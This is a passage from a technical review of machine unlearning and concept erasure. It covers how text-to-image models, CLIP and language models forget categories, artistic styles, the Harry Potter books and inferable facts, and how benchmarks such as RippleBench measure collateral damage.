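| Kitchen | 94.5 | 58.9–66.1 |
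| Indoor | 86.0 | 57.4–62.2 |

It would be natural to expect that erasing "vehicle" would at least remove cars, which are about as typical as vehicles get. But the edited models went on drawing cars and bicycles almost as well as before. In seven of the 11 superclasses, members got through more than 80% of the time whichever method the team used. (Saha and colleagues put the number at six in their introduction and eight in their discussion, but their table shows seven.)

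Some of these superclasses are odd targets. MS-COCO's "outdoor" category includes benches and fire hydrants, but few people who asked a model to forget "outdoor" would be thinking of fire hydrants. CLIP also had to choose only among superclasses, so it could still have counted a badly drawn car as a vehicle. The methods removed the word for each category, while its members have their own names, and the finding holds up well where membership is clear, as with cars as vehicles or pizza as food.

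The edits could also remove an object but leave its attribute, which often moved to a second object that wasn't supposed to have it. With "bench" erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird. The unedited model already made this kind of mistake in 35% of pictures, and the edits raised that to between 52% and 61%.

Erasing an object's size, colour and material variants, such as "red couch", one at a time worked better than erasing them together. When Saha and colleagues removed all 63 variants of "couch" and "teddy bear" at once, the models still drew couches and bear-like toys. When they removed the variants in sequence, no model drew a teddy bear, although two still produced something like a couch. The team didn't test whether erasing cars, buses and bicycles in sequence would also erase vehicles in general. If it did, the developer would need to list every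 kind of vehicle and decide whether to include borderline cases such as lawn-mowers.

### Writing the boundary down

Some newer methods require the developer to specify which concepts are related to the target. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to erase many specific concepts, such as macaws, jays and bald eagles, while keeping the parent concept, "bird". Earlier methods damage the parent as the number of erased concepts grows. After 30 erasures under "person" or "bird", several models could no longer draw a coherent person or bird.

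Their method first asks a language model to sort the targets into groups and name a parent for each group. A second program outlines the target in training pictures. Training then discourages the generator from linking the target's name to the outlined area, and preserves its normal behaviour everywhere else. To protect the parent, the method restricts which changes are possible. In the layers that carry information from the prompt into the picture, it computes

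$$o = Wh + ABh$$

where $h$ represents the text, $W$ holds the original weights, and $A$ and $B$ are two small matrices that make up the edit. Tu and colleagues take several descriptions of the parent and find the main directions along which they lie. They choose $B$ so that $Bh = 0$ for anything within those directions, then freeze it and train only $A$. The edit therefore does nothing to "bird", whatever training does to $A$. It can still change "macaw", to the extent that "macaw" points somewhere that "bird" doesn't. The idea is close to deleting the difference between a child and its parent, as the geometry of Park and colleagues would suggest.

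Tu and colleagues erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four pornographic concepts together. A classifier then recognised the erased objects in 4.2% of pictures, and 100 other objects that were meant to be kept in 65.0%. With MACE, the method they built on, the rates were 9.2% and 50.6%. The broader version of ESD lowered the rate for erased objects to 1.3%, but the rate for the objects that should have been kept was only 7.6%.

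Choosing $B$ carefully seems to matter less than the theory implies. With both matrices free to change, pictures scored 25.19 for how well they matched the parent. Freezing a random $B$ raised the score to 26.08, and freezing the specially built one raised it to 26.21. A few random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions will be nearly perpendicular to "bird" anyway, which may be why a random $B$ does almost as well.

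If a model is made to forget "macaw" but the parent concept "bird" works exactly as before, a prompt for a bird may still sometimes produce a macaw. The parent score doesn't reflect this failure, because it measures only whether the picture fits the word "bird", and a picture of a macaw does.

FADE, the method in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (Thakral, Glaser and colleagues, 2025), protects the target's siblings instead of its parent. It generates pictures of every concept on a list, such as all the dog breeds in a dataset, converts them to vectors with an image encoder, and averages the vectors for each breed. The five breeds whose averages are most similar to the target's become its neighbourhood. Training then moves the model's output for the target away from the original output and towards a neutral one, and penalises any change in how the model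 draws the neighbours.

The team erased nine targets, three each from collections of dogs, flowers and birds. The table shows the range across the nine.

| Method | Target erased (%) | Neighbours still recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Receler | 100 | 0.1–6.3 |
| ESD | 100 | 4–48 |
| UCE | 98–100 | 32–61 |
| SPM | 34–99 | 62–95 |
| FADE | 99.6–100 | 90–97 |

Receler achieved perfect erasure by wiping out nearly the whole neighbourhood, which a test on unrelated objects would have largely missed. FADE's results suggest that dog breeds pass the independence test, at least as a classifier sees them. The comparison does favour FADE, because it trained on the same five neighbours that the table scores and the other methods weren't told which breeds to protect. (Thakral and colleagues also ran a test with ten neighbours, and FADE held up.)

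Forty volunteers looked at real examples and then judged whether the edited models had removed each target and kept its neighbours. They gave FADE a combined score of 59.5 out of 100, much lower than the 94.6 to 98.6 it got from the classifiers, but still ahead of the next method, which scored 49.4. Perhaps the volunteers couldn't tell one tern from another, in which case birdwatchers would have been better judges. But the team had also adjusted the classifiers using pictures from the original generator, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise the generator's version of a tern rather than a real one.

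A list of breeds also has no category for a dog that is half Welsh springer and half cocker spaniel. FADE protects the cocker spaniel and removes the Welsh springer, and the effect on the cross depends on how the edit generalises.

### Which synonyms count

In *ICED*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to separate the target from everything else within a single picture. They edit CLIP itself, which recognises pictures and doesn't draw them. A language model that can read images describes the forget set, and its descriptions become a vocabulary of concepts. The method then expresses each picture as a sum of a few of these concepts by minimising

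$$\lVert Cw - z \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

where $z$ represents the picture, the columns of $C$ represent the concepts, and the weights $w$ can't be negative. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps most weights at zero. To forget a target, the method sets the weights of "the target concept and its synonyms" to zero, and trains CLIP to match what remains while separating it from the target.

This worked well on animals. One version of CLIP recognised box turtles 68% of the time before the edit and 1.2% afterwards, while its accuracy on related animals that it was meant to keep recognising rose from 48.7% to 50.7%. In another test, the edited model no longer retrieved pictures of marmosets but could still find other monkeys.

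Lin and colleagues don't give a rule for which words count as synonyms, and the choice can change the target considerably. Suppose the method describes a photograph as 0.5 "marmoset", 0.3 "small monkey" and 0.2 "branch". Suppose also that the word "marmoset" overlaps fully with the concept "marmoset" and by 0.7 with "small monkey", while the word "monkey" overlaps by 0.6 with "marmoset" and by 0.9 with "small monkey". Neither word overlaps with "branch".

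| Weights set to zero | Score for "marmoset" | Score for "monkey" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| "Marmoset" | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| "Marmoset" and "small monkey" | 0 | 0 |

If "small monkey" doesn't count as a synonym for "marmoset", the model still partly recognises the animal in the photograph as a marmoset, but if it does, the model no longer recognises the animal even as a monkey. A model trained without images of marmosets would probably still classify it as a monkey, as the reference model of Zhu and colleagues still classified most boys and girls as people.

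Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues prove that when the method deletes the target's weights, the score for any other word changes by at most the total weight deleted times that word's greatest overlap with the deleted concepts. They acknowledge that heavily overlapping concepts are harder to separate. Marmosets are monkeys, so those two concepts would overlap even with a cleaner vocabulary.

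Even concrete objects can be difficult targets. Xie and colleagues describe a method that learns each target from four photographs and struggles with categories such as "church". A church is easy to recognize, but it shares walls, windows and towers with many other buildings.

### How researchers measure style

Tu and colleagues' method depends on outlining the target in a picture. A style has no outline because, as *Obliviate* (2026) puts it, it "saturates the entire canvas" through the brushstrokes, colours and textures. A method for removing a style therefore has to separate it from the rest of the picture by something other than location, and needs a way to measure it.

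In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) define style as the overall characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or movement. In practice, they treat two pictures by the same artist as having the same style. They say this definition is "not a golden truth" and that they chose it because it let them build a dataset.

Somepalli and colleagues collected 511,921 images whose captions contained any of 3,840 style tags, mostly names of artists, movements and media. They then trained a network to place images with a shared tag close together. Image-recognition systems often learn to ignore changes in colour and sharpness, because a blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog. Somepalli and colleagues did not add such changes to their training images, because colour and texture are part of style.

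The test used 80,096 artworks by 1,119 artists. Given one picture, the network had to find the most similar one in a large collection, and the match was by the same artist 64.6% of the time. A random match would succeed 0.09% of the time, so the network had learned a lot about what distinguishes artists. Most of its errors were between artists in the same movement. It often confused Claude Monet with Gustave Loiseau and Alfred Sisley, who also painted Impressionist landscapes, and Pablo Picasso with his fellow Cubist Georges Braque.

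Thirty people without art training did worse than most of the automatic systems at picking which of four pictures was by the same artist as a reference picture. Somepalli and colleagues suspect that even a perfect judge of style would score well below 100%.

Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, asked whether each artist has a recognisable style. They gathered about 91,000 paintings by 372 artists, with at least 100 works each, and trained a classifier to name the artist. It named the right artist for 72.8% of individual paintings it hadn't seen. When they combined its predictions across a whole set of an artist's paintings, and required at least half to agree, it identified 89.3% of the artists.

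This suggests that style belongs more to a body of work than to any one picture. A painter can have a recognisable style and still produce many paintings that nobody would recognise as theirs. This complicates unlearning, because a generator produces one picture at a time and somebody has to decide whether each one is in the style.

A classifier that only outputs a name wouldn't help an artist explain a complaint to a court, so the team also built a version that uses words. It tags each painting from a list of 260 tags, such as "simple colors" or "broad brushwork", and looks for combinations that only one artist uses repeatedly. This version named the right artist 61.6% of the time. In this collection, only Loiseau had the combination "landscape, simple colors, impressionistic". But the collection also included Monet, and most people would apply all three tags to his work, so the combination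 may be unique to Loiseau only because of how the program assigns tags.

Human judges also disagreed about the tags. Moayeri and colleagues showed each of 1,000 tagged images to three people and asked whether the tag fitted. A majority rejected the tag in 17% of cases, but all three gave the same answer in only 51%. That is roughly what would happen if each person independently gave the more popular answer four times out of five. Each tag described only one aspect of a painting, such as its colours or brushwork, so people might agree less about a whole style, or more if they could compare the picture with real examples.

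### Separating the style from the subject

An evaluator also has to check that erasing a style hasn't erased the subjects of the pictures. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) tests whether a model that has forgotten Van Gogh can still draw stars and imitate the styles of Picasso, Monet and Matisse.

*UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a dataset of stylised images, makes such checks systematic by combining styles with kinds of object. If the target is the cartoon style, the evaluator asks for different objects in cartoon style to see whether the style is gone, for objects in other styles to see whether those styles survive, and for objects alone to see whether the model can still draw them. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) uses this design to test erasing styles while keeping dogs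 and sandwiches, and the reverse.

The design gives clean scores partly because any style in the dataset can go with any object. Real painters often favor particular subjects, such as Paris streets for Antoine Blanchard and saints for Fra Angelico. Somepalli and colleagues found that when they asked Stable Diffusion for a dog in an artist's style, the style came through less well for artists whose paintings closely resembled one another (the correlation was 0.57). When they named two artists and no subject, most of the pictures showed women, because those artists often painted women. An artist's name therefore influences the subject of a picture as well as its style, so erasing what Blanchard's name contributes may also impair the model's pictures of Paris streets.

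Results also depend on how a style's removal is judged. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) tests its method on ten *UnlearnCanvas* styles and uses CLIP to decide whether each style is gone. But *EGLOCE* (2026) warns that CLIP is largely blind to the fine textures that define a style, so its score for an artist's name can fall even when people see no difference. "Largely blind" seems a little strong, since an ordinary CLIP model in Somepalli and colleagues' test matched paintings to the right artist 59.4% of the time. The model also tended to match pictures by subject, though, so some of that success may have come from recognising artists' usual subjects.

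*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* uses GPT-5 as its judge instead, and *EGLOCE* uses ChatGPT 5.1. These models have more knowledge of art, but they apply their own boundary for each style, which a developer can't inspect.

### Four hard cases

A developer could define an artist's style by the artist's name, by who made the picture, or by how the picture looks. These definitions usually cover the same pictures, but they differ in some cases that matter to a person asking for the style to be forgotten.

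| Picture | Defined by name | Defined by maker | Defined by look |
|---|---|---|---|
| The artist's early work, unlike the later work | Only if the name evokes it | Inside | Outside, if the later work sets the standard |
| A faithful imitation by someone else | Outside, unless the prompt names the artist | Outside | Inside |
| Work by another member of the same movement | Outside | Outside | Borderline |
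| A generated picture from a description with no name | Outside | No human maker | Inside, if it looks right |

Picasso's Blue Period paintings look almost nothing like his Cubist work. Somepalli and colleagues summarise an artist with a sort of prototype, the average of the network's outputs for their paintings. If the network represented an artist's two periods as perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average would point halfway between them. Once the average is rescaled to length one, a painting from either period would have a similarity of only 0.71 to the prototype. Somepalli and colleagues suggest that a score above 0.8 strongly indicates an artist's style and a score below 0.5 indicates its absence, so this artist's real paintings would all be doubtful cases. Real periods probably overlap more than that, but an average can still correspond to a painting that the artist never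 made.

A generator may also associate an artist's name with only one period of their work. When Somepalli and colleagues asked for a painting in the styles of both Picasso and Gustav Klimt, they mostly got Picasso's Cubism. Erasing the name "Picasso" might therefore stop the generator from producing Cubist pictures but not ones in the style of his Blue Period.

Moayeri and colleagues require a style to be distinguishable from other artists' styles. About one in ten of their artists failed this test, including Palma il Giovane, whose work closely resembles that of other Italian Renaissance painters. By this standard, an artist could lose a recognisable style because someone else learned to copy it perfectly. Kelly McKernan would presumably say that such a copy is what the request was about. Distinguishability is therefore a poor test of whether an artist has a style to protect, though it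 may be a fair test of whether a classifier can find one.

Artistic movements and individual artists overlap in the benchmarks. The ten styles in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* include both Cubism and Picasso, and both Impressionism and Monet. The method is scored partly on keeping the styles that aren't the target, so a model that forgets Cubism and also loses most of what makes a picture look like a Picasso would apparently be penalized. A developer who wanted to remove Cubism might consider that loss part of removing it thoroughly. ESD's broader edit, which removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from other artists' styles, also raises the question of whether changes to related styles are damage or part of forgetting the target.

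Users can also ask for a style without naming the artist. Moayeri and colleagues describe Van Gogh's style as expressive wavy lines, bright unblended colours and choppy, textured brushwork, and a user could type a similar description into a generator. There is no reason to expect an edit to the name alone to affect that prompt. Users can even skip the description, because existing techniques can pick up a style from a few sample images and combine it with a new prompt, as *DiffSim* (2024) explains.

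One artist's case suggests that removal may achieve little against determined users. Somepalli and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could imitate the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski but version 2.1 couldn't. They later learned of a report in the news site Decrypt that his work had been left out of the newer model's training data, which is good evidence that their measure works. According to its headline, AI artists had brought his style back.

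### What copyright protects

US copyright law doesn't define an artist's style for someone who wants a model to forget it, because the law protects works. Under section 102 of the Copyright Act, protection covers original works fixed in a tangible form, such as a painting or a digital file, and doesn't extend to ideas, concepts or methods. Moayeri and colleagues state that copyright doesn't protect an artist's style. They suggest that this is partly because styles are hard to define and partly because imitation by humans never made protection seem urgent.

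The first part of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2024, covers digital replicas, which are realistic imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. The Office received "many comments" asking for protection against AI outputs that imitate an artist's style, according to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*. The law firm Schwabe's summary says the Office recommended a new federal law on digital replicas but advised against extending it to artistic style.

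A picture in someone's style can still infringe copyright if it is too close to a particular work. US courts ask whether the two are substantially similar, in both their individual elements and their overall look and feel. Generators seem to copy styles more readily than specific works. Moayeri and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2 for 1,500 Van Gogh paintings by title. Few of the results nearly duplicated the originals, but elements of his style appeared consistently.

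But Van Gogh is unusually easy to imitate. Moayeri and colleagues also prompted three generators with artwork titles and the names of all 372 artists, and their classifier recognised only 20.2% of the artists on average. The 16 most recognisable included Monet and Renoir, as well as living artists such as Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka. The generators were from 2022 and 2023, so newer ones may do better. For many of the other artists, it isn't clear that the generators tested had learned a distinct style that a developer could remove.

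If McKernan asked a developer to stop a generator from reproducing 40 particular paintings, the developer could compare its output with those paintings. The comparison would need a threshold, but the law gives some guidance on what counts as too similar. To ask for the removal of a style, McKernan would also have to specify which paintings define it, whether prompts without the artist's name count, whether users may upload sample images, and who decides when a new picture is too close.

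The request would also affect painters who independently developed a similar style. They are free to work in it and sell the results, and might want to use the generator too. If the developer erases the style and not just McKernan's name, these painters lose the ability to generate images in that style, which McKernan had no legal right to take away.

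## Topics and the facts connected to them

Copyright was also one motive for the best-known attempt to make a language model forget a whole topic. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the Harry Potter novels from Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. The topic looks easier to define than a painter's style because the books have a fixed text and many invented names.

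### What counted as Harry Potter

The forget set contained the books (2.1 million tokens) and another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them.

Gradient ascent was poorly suited to this because most words in a novel have little to do with its story. If a character says "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", penalising that word mostly damages the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves. Eldan and Russinovich instead trained the model to continue each passage as a model never trained on the books might, combining two ways of estimating those continuations.

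For one, GPT-4 read passages and listed expressions specific to the books, each with a generic substitute. "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy". The list grew to about 1,500 terms. The team swapped in the substitutes and recorded what the original model predicted next. For the other, they trained a second copy of the model further on the books, until it steered almost any text towards Harry Potter, and marked down every word that this copy favoured:

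$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{base}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here each $v$ lists the scores a model gives to every possible next word, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\alpha$ was 5. The team took the highest-scoring word as the new correct answer and trained the model to give it after the original text.

Training the model to forget the Harry Potter books took about one GPU hour, compared with 184,000 to build it. The model's score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its scores on common benchmarks dropped by at most three percentage points. When someone asked who Harry Potter was, the edited model's reply described him as a British actor, writer and director.

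GPT-4's list of replacements largely defined what the model was supposed to forget. It replaced "Apparition" with "Teleportation" and "house-elves" with "magic servants", so magic in general was apparently supposed to stay. But the familiarity score also counted completions about wizards and fantasy, at a lower weight, if the prompt hadn't hinted at those themes. The training and the test therefore used slightly different boundaries for the topic.

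Eldan and Russinovich's treatment of encyclopedia-level knowledge is harder to reconcile, because they count both keeping it and losing it as faults. Their edited model still named Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools, although it credited the school to a series called "Harry Hex". They call this a leak, and suspect that such traces survived because the forget set left out things like merchandise and the theme park. Elsewhere they warn that the method might make a model forget the Wikipedia article about the books, which they call an unwanted side effect.

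The procedure doesn't determine whether the model should retain facts about J. K. Rowling's life, the cast of the films, or the conventions of boarding-school fiction. Pupils in many older English school stories also belong to rival houses and play matches against each other, so a model that lost these conventions would have lost more than information about Harry Potter.

Eldan and Russinovich expected non-fiction to be harder to remove than the novels because it has fewer distinctive names to list. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) later reported that removing even the novels was harder than the first results suggested.

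### Facts that follow from other facts

Choosing a single fact as the target doesn't avoid these problems. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) shows why with an invented family. Suppose a model must forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If it still retains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, anyone who extracts those two facts can work out the target fact.

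They call a fact deeply unlearned if nobody can deduce it from what remains. Let $K$ be everything the model knows, $R$ a set of rules of inference, and $\Omega(K, R)$ everything that follows from $K$ by those rules. Removing a set of facts $U$ deeply unlearns the fact $k$ if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

For Camila, $U$ has to contain the target and either the marriage or Xavier's fatherhood. There is no logical reason to prefer one over the other. The number of options also grows quickly. If three separate pairs of facts each imply the target, a developer has to remove at least one fact from each pair, and choosing one from each gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 options. For more than half the facts in their test data, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different sets that would be sufficient without including any unnecessary facts. A request to forget one fact therefore has several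 equally effective boundaries, each of which removes a different set of facts.

The rule is also not certain to hold, because Camila could be Wyatt's stepmother. The two remaining facts make the target likely, but a shared surname or address might too. Wu and colleagues use a fixed list of 48 rules to determine which inferences count. A real developer would have to decide how strong a clue must be before it belongs to the target.

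To test existing methods, the team trained four language models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time. They measured how much of a sufficient set each method removed and how many of the other facts survived. No method reached 80% on both. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest. When it removed at least 80% of a sufficient set, it kept 77% of the other facts on average, so removing one relationship also removed nearly a quarter of about 700 other facts. Jobs and birthplaces survived better than family ties. However, the methods were given only the target fact and not told which supporting facts to remove, so the results depended partly on luck.

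*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents DUMIC, a method for finding which connected facts to remove along with a target fact. In the paper's example, the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from their having the same parents. DUMIC searches the model for chains of facts that lead from Ron to Ginny and checks that each chain supports the target. It then looks for a set of facts whose removal would break every chain, choosing the set in which the model has the least total confidence.

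Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.90 that Molly is Ron's mother, 0.80 that Arthur is Ginny's father and 0.70 that Molly is her mother. The confidences add up to 1.85 for Ron's parents and 1.50 for Ginny's. DUMIC would therefore remove the facts about Ginny's parents, because their total is lower, even though the request was about both siblings.

The team chose the 100 facts from the Harry Potter books with the most supporting chains. The table gives results for gradient ascent, with 1 as the best score on each measure. "Chains weakened" measures how much less reliably the model produces the supporting facts, and "nearby facts" is the share of questions about the surrounding characters that the model answers as before.

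| Model | What the developer removes | Chains weakened | Nearby facts | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target and all support found | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target and cheapest cut | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Gemma4-31B | Target only | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Gemma4-31B | Target and all support found | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
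| Gemma4-31B | Target and cheapest cut | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

On Qwen, the cheapest cut weakened most of the chains but cost many more nearby facts than removing the target alone. On Gemma, it did no extra damage to nearby facts, but it also left more of the chains usable. (Gemma's zeros probably mean that the training broke something more basic than its knowledge of the Weasleys.)

DUMIC can only cut the chains it finds. On Gemma it found 1,376 valid chains, while a search of a map the team had built from the books found 2,794. It also became less effective as requests accumulated. Across five unlearning methods on Qwen, the average score for weakening chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. An attacker could look for the remaining chains. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a powerful language model as the attacker in tests.

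### Changing a belief and giving one up

Philosophers studied this problem long before anyone tried to edit a language model. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out conditions for contraction, which means giving up a belief without adopting its opposite. If other beliefs imply that belief, some of them must be given up too, and logic doesn't determine which. Later versions of the theory rank beliefs by how entrenched they are and drop the least entrenched first.

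DUMIC does something similar, ranking facts by the model's confidence. That seems a reasonable default, but confidence doesn't measure a fact's value. A model tends to be most confident about famous facts, so the method will tend to cut obscure ones, and an obscure fact may be the one a particular user needs.

Researchers who edit facts, rather than delete them, also have to account for related facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "ripple effect" for the further updates that one edit implies. For example, a model that learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also conclude that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Prominent editing methods often failed to make such updates, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked best. These failures are a problem for forgetting a single fact, because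 an edit that changes the model's answer to one question may leave its answers to related questions unchanged.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase et al., 2024) lists 12 open problems with model editing, including how to define it and whether language models have beliefs that can be edited. The paper compares edited models with an ideal Bayesian agent, which updates its probabilities correctly whenever it receives new evidence.

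That standard fits editing better than forgetting, because Bayes' rule describes how to update on new evidence, and forgetting requires removing evidence already used. The right result could be defined as what the agent would have believed without that evidence, which is the idea behind a reference model. This works when the target is a document. But thousands of sentences suggest that Ron and Ginny are siblings, many without using the word, and someone would have to decide which ones count as evidence.

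### Whether facts have edges of their own

These cases suggest that to remove a fact, a developer must also remove whatever implies it. Those supporting facts have support of their own, so there is no natural place to stop. The philosopher W. V. Quine held a related view, that beliefs form a single web and we test them against experience together instead of one at a time. If Quine is right, no fact is cleanly separate from the rest, and making a model forget one means damaging the part of the web around it.

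The argument wrongly treats every connection as equally strong. The fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings is strongly connected to who their parents are, weakly connected to which school they attend, and not connected at all to the boiling point of water. The developer can stop where the connections become too weak to matter. That point may be hard to choose, but the same is true of the threshold for what counts as "furniture".

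In a neural network, researchers can measure at least one kind of connection. Suppose the developer raises the model's error on fact $A$ by taking a small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient, the direction in which that error grows fastest. The error on another fact, $B$, changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_B \approx \eta\,\nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

Forgetting $A$ also damages $B$ if the two gradients point the same way, but not if they are perpendicular, at least for small steps. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared gradients in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* and found that their similarity correlated with how well an edit carried over to related facts.

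A model may strongly connect facts that a person would not expect to be related. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) traces the unwanted side effects of editing mainly to correlations in the model's internal representations, and finds that the model arranges knowledge differently from people in some ways. A developer who protects only the facts that seem obviously related may therefore miss others that are strongly connected.

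### Damage at a distance

Rinberg and colleagues base RippleBench, their test of how damage spreads, on three definitions. The knowledge-delta is the fall in a model's performance on a concept $c$ after an edit turns the model $\theta$ into $\theta'$:

$$\Delta_U(\theta,\theta')(c) = U(\theta,c) - U(\theta',c)$$

Here $U$ is usually the share of multiple-choice questions that the model gets right. A semantic distance is any non-negative number that expresses how far apart two concepts are. It needn't be the same in both directions. The ripple effect at distance $x$ is the average knowledge-delta over all concepts $c'$ at that distance from the target:

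$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_U(\theta,\theta')(c') \;\big|\; d(c,c') = x\big]$$

Plotting this against distance gives a ripple curve. The definitions don't include a standard for a good curve, because that depends on what the developer wanted to remove.

The team started from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. A language model named the topic of each question, which gave 584 seed topics. For each topic, a search program ranked the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles. The language model then extracted facts from each article and wrote five questions about them, for a total of 352,961 different questions.

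In the ranking for the influenza B virus, the ten nearest articles include other flu viruses. Avian influenza and viral pneumonia rank between 10th and 50th, herd immunity and DNA sequencing between 250th and 500th, and later articles include film lists and a European missile-defence project. But the same rank can reflect different degrees of similarity in different subjects. The 400th article for influenza may still be about disease, while the 50th for the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be off topic. The main results therefore use a direct measure of similarity between articles.

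To check the distances, Rinberg and colleagues showed people a topic and two candidate neighbours and asked which was closer. When one candidate was among the ten nearest and the other was far away, people's answers matched the program's distances 85% to 97% of the time. When both were far away, the match was no better than chance. The distances can therefore separate close neighbours from remote ones, but they can't show exactly where one subject ends.

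The team tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. All eight reduced accuracy most near the target, but they differed in how accuracy changed with distance. With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance increased. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set, and TAR, which is designed to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge, both caused a steep loss at every distance. Earlier evaluations had reported little loss for these methods on MMLU, the general exam.

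Some of the damage to distant topics may arise because RippleBench measures distance from several seed topics at once. An article can be 400th on the list for one seed topic and second for another, and the benchmark counts it at both distances. Each question appears nearly eight times on average. Since the models had unlearned a whole field of hazardous biology, they may do worse on an article far from anthrax because it is close to smallpox. This probably makes the curves flatter than they would be for a single topic.

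Rinberg and colleagues also found that models that did badly on the original WMDP questions did much better on questions about the Wikipedia articles nearest the target. They call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and suspect that the unlearning methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the concept mostly intact. Ambiguous names such as Agent Orange also contribute to the gap. It shrank when the team measured distance by similarity instead of rank.

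The gap might also arise because the WMDP questions test specialised hazardous knowledge, while the new questions test facts from an encyclopedia. A model that had lost only the specialised details would show the same gap, and many developers would consider that a success. The curve alone doesn't show whether the model forgot precisely the dangerous details or only shallowly forgot the familiar questions.

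The curves seem to depend more on the method than on the model. ELM produced nearly identical curves in the Llama, Mistral, Zephyr and Yi model families. RMU, which scrambles activations on the forget text, also produced similar curves in Llama and Zephyr, the only families where the team ran it. If the curves mostly reflected how a model organises biology, we would expect larger differences between models. But these models probably learned from similar text, so they may organise the subject in similar ways.

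The boundary of what a model forgets also depends on when training stops, even with the same method and forget set. As unlearning continued, accuracy kept falling with RMU, while with ELM it fell sharply and then partly recovered.

### Whether well-connected facts are harder to remove

If connections help a model to recall a fact, the best-connected facts in a topic might survive unlearning most often. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this on Harry Potter and on US senators from 2000 to 2010. For each subject they drew a graph that links people, places and other items that appear together in the source text. They then scored each prompt by the items it mentions:

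$$\text{score} = \sum_{n} \mathrm{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\mathrm{hops}(n)}$$

where $\mathrm{freq}(n)$ is how often the prompt mentions item $n$, and $\mathrm{hops}(n)$ is the number of links between that item and the nearest central figure. Naming Harry once adds 1, and naming something two links away from him adds about 0.72.

The study compared four models, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, before and after two kinds of unlearning. One was Eldan and Russinovich's method, and the other combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on a retain set.

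| Model | Correlation between a prompt's score and correct recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After Eldan and Russinovich's method | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with the penalty | −0.14 to −0.25 |

The change of sign appeared in both subjects and all four models. Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact shares its weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. Replacing the books' words with generic ones may only weaken the output and leave the route to the fact in place. If so, a fact's connections make it easier to remove with gradient ascent but harder to remove with word replacement, and there is no fixed ranking of facts from easy to hard.

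The correlations after gradient ascent are consistent but small, accounting for 2% to 6% of the variation in recall. The score is also a rough measure of how connected a fact is, because it is assigned to the prompt rather than to the fact. In the Harry Potter graph each item has about 55 links on average, so most items are probably only a step or two from a main character. The score would then be little more than a count of names. Three similar measures, which correlate almost perfectly with the score, each predicted recall barely better than chance, although pooling results with opposite signs might explain some of that.

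Shah and colleagues also rewrote prompts to raise or lower their scores, and argue that the results show a causal effect. After unlearning with Eldan and Russinovich's method, raising the scores of low-scoring prompts increased correct recall from 0.11 to 0.69. After unlearning with gradient ascent, raising the scores of low-scoring prompts reduced correct recall from 0.13 to 0.04, and lowering the scores of high-scoring prompts increased recall from 0.37 to 0.62.

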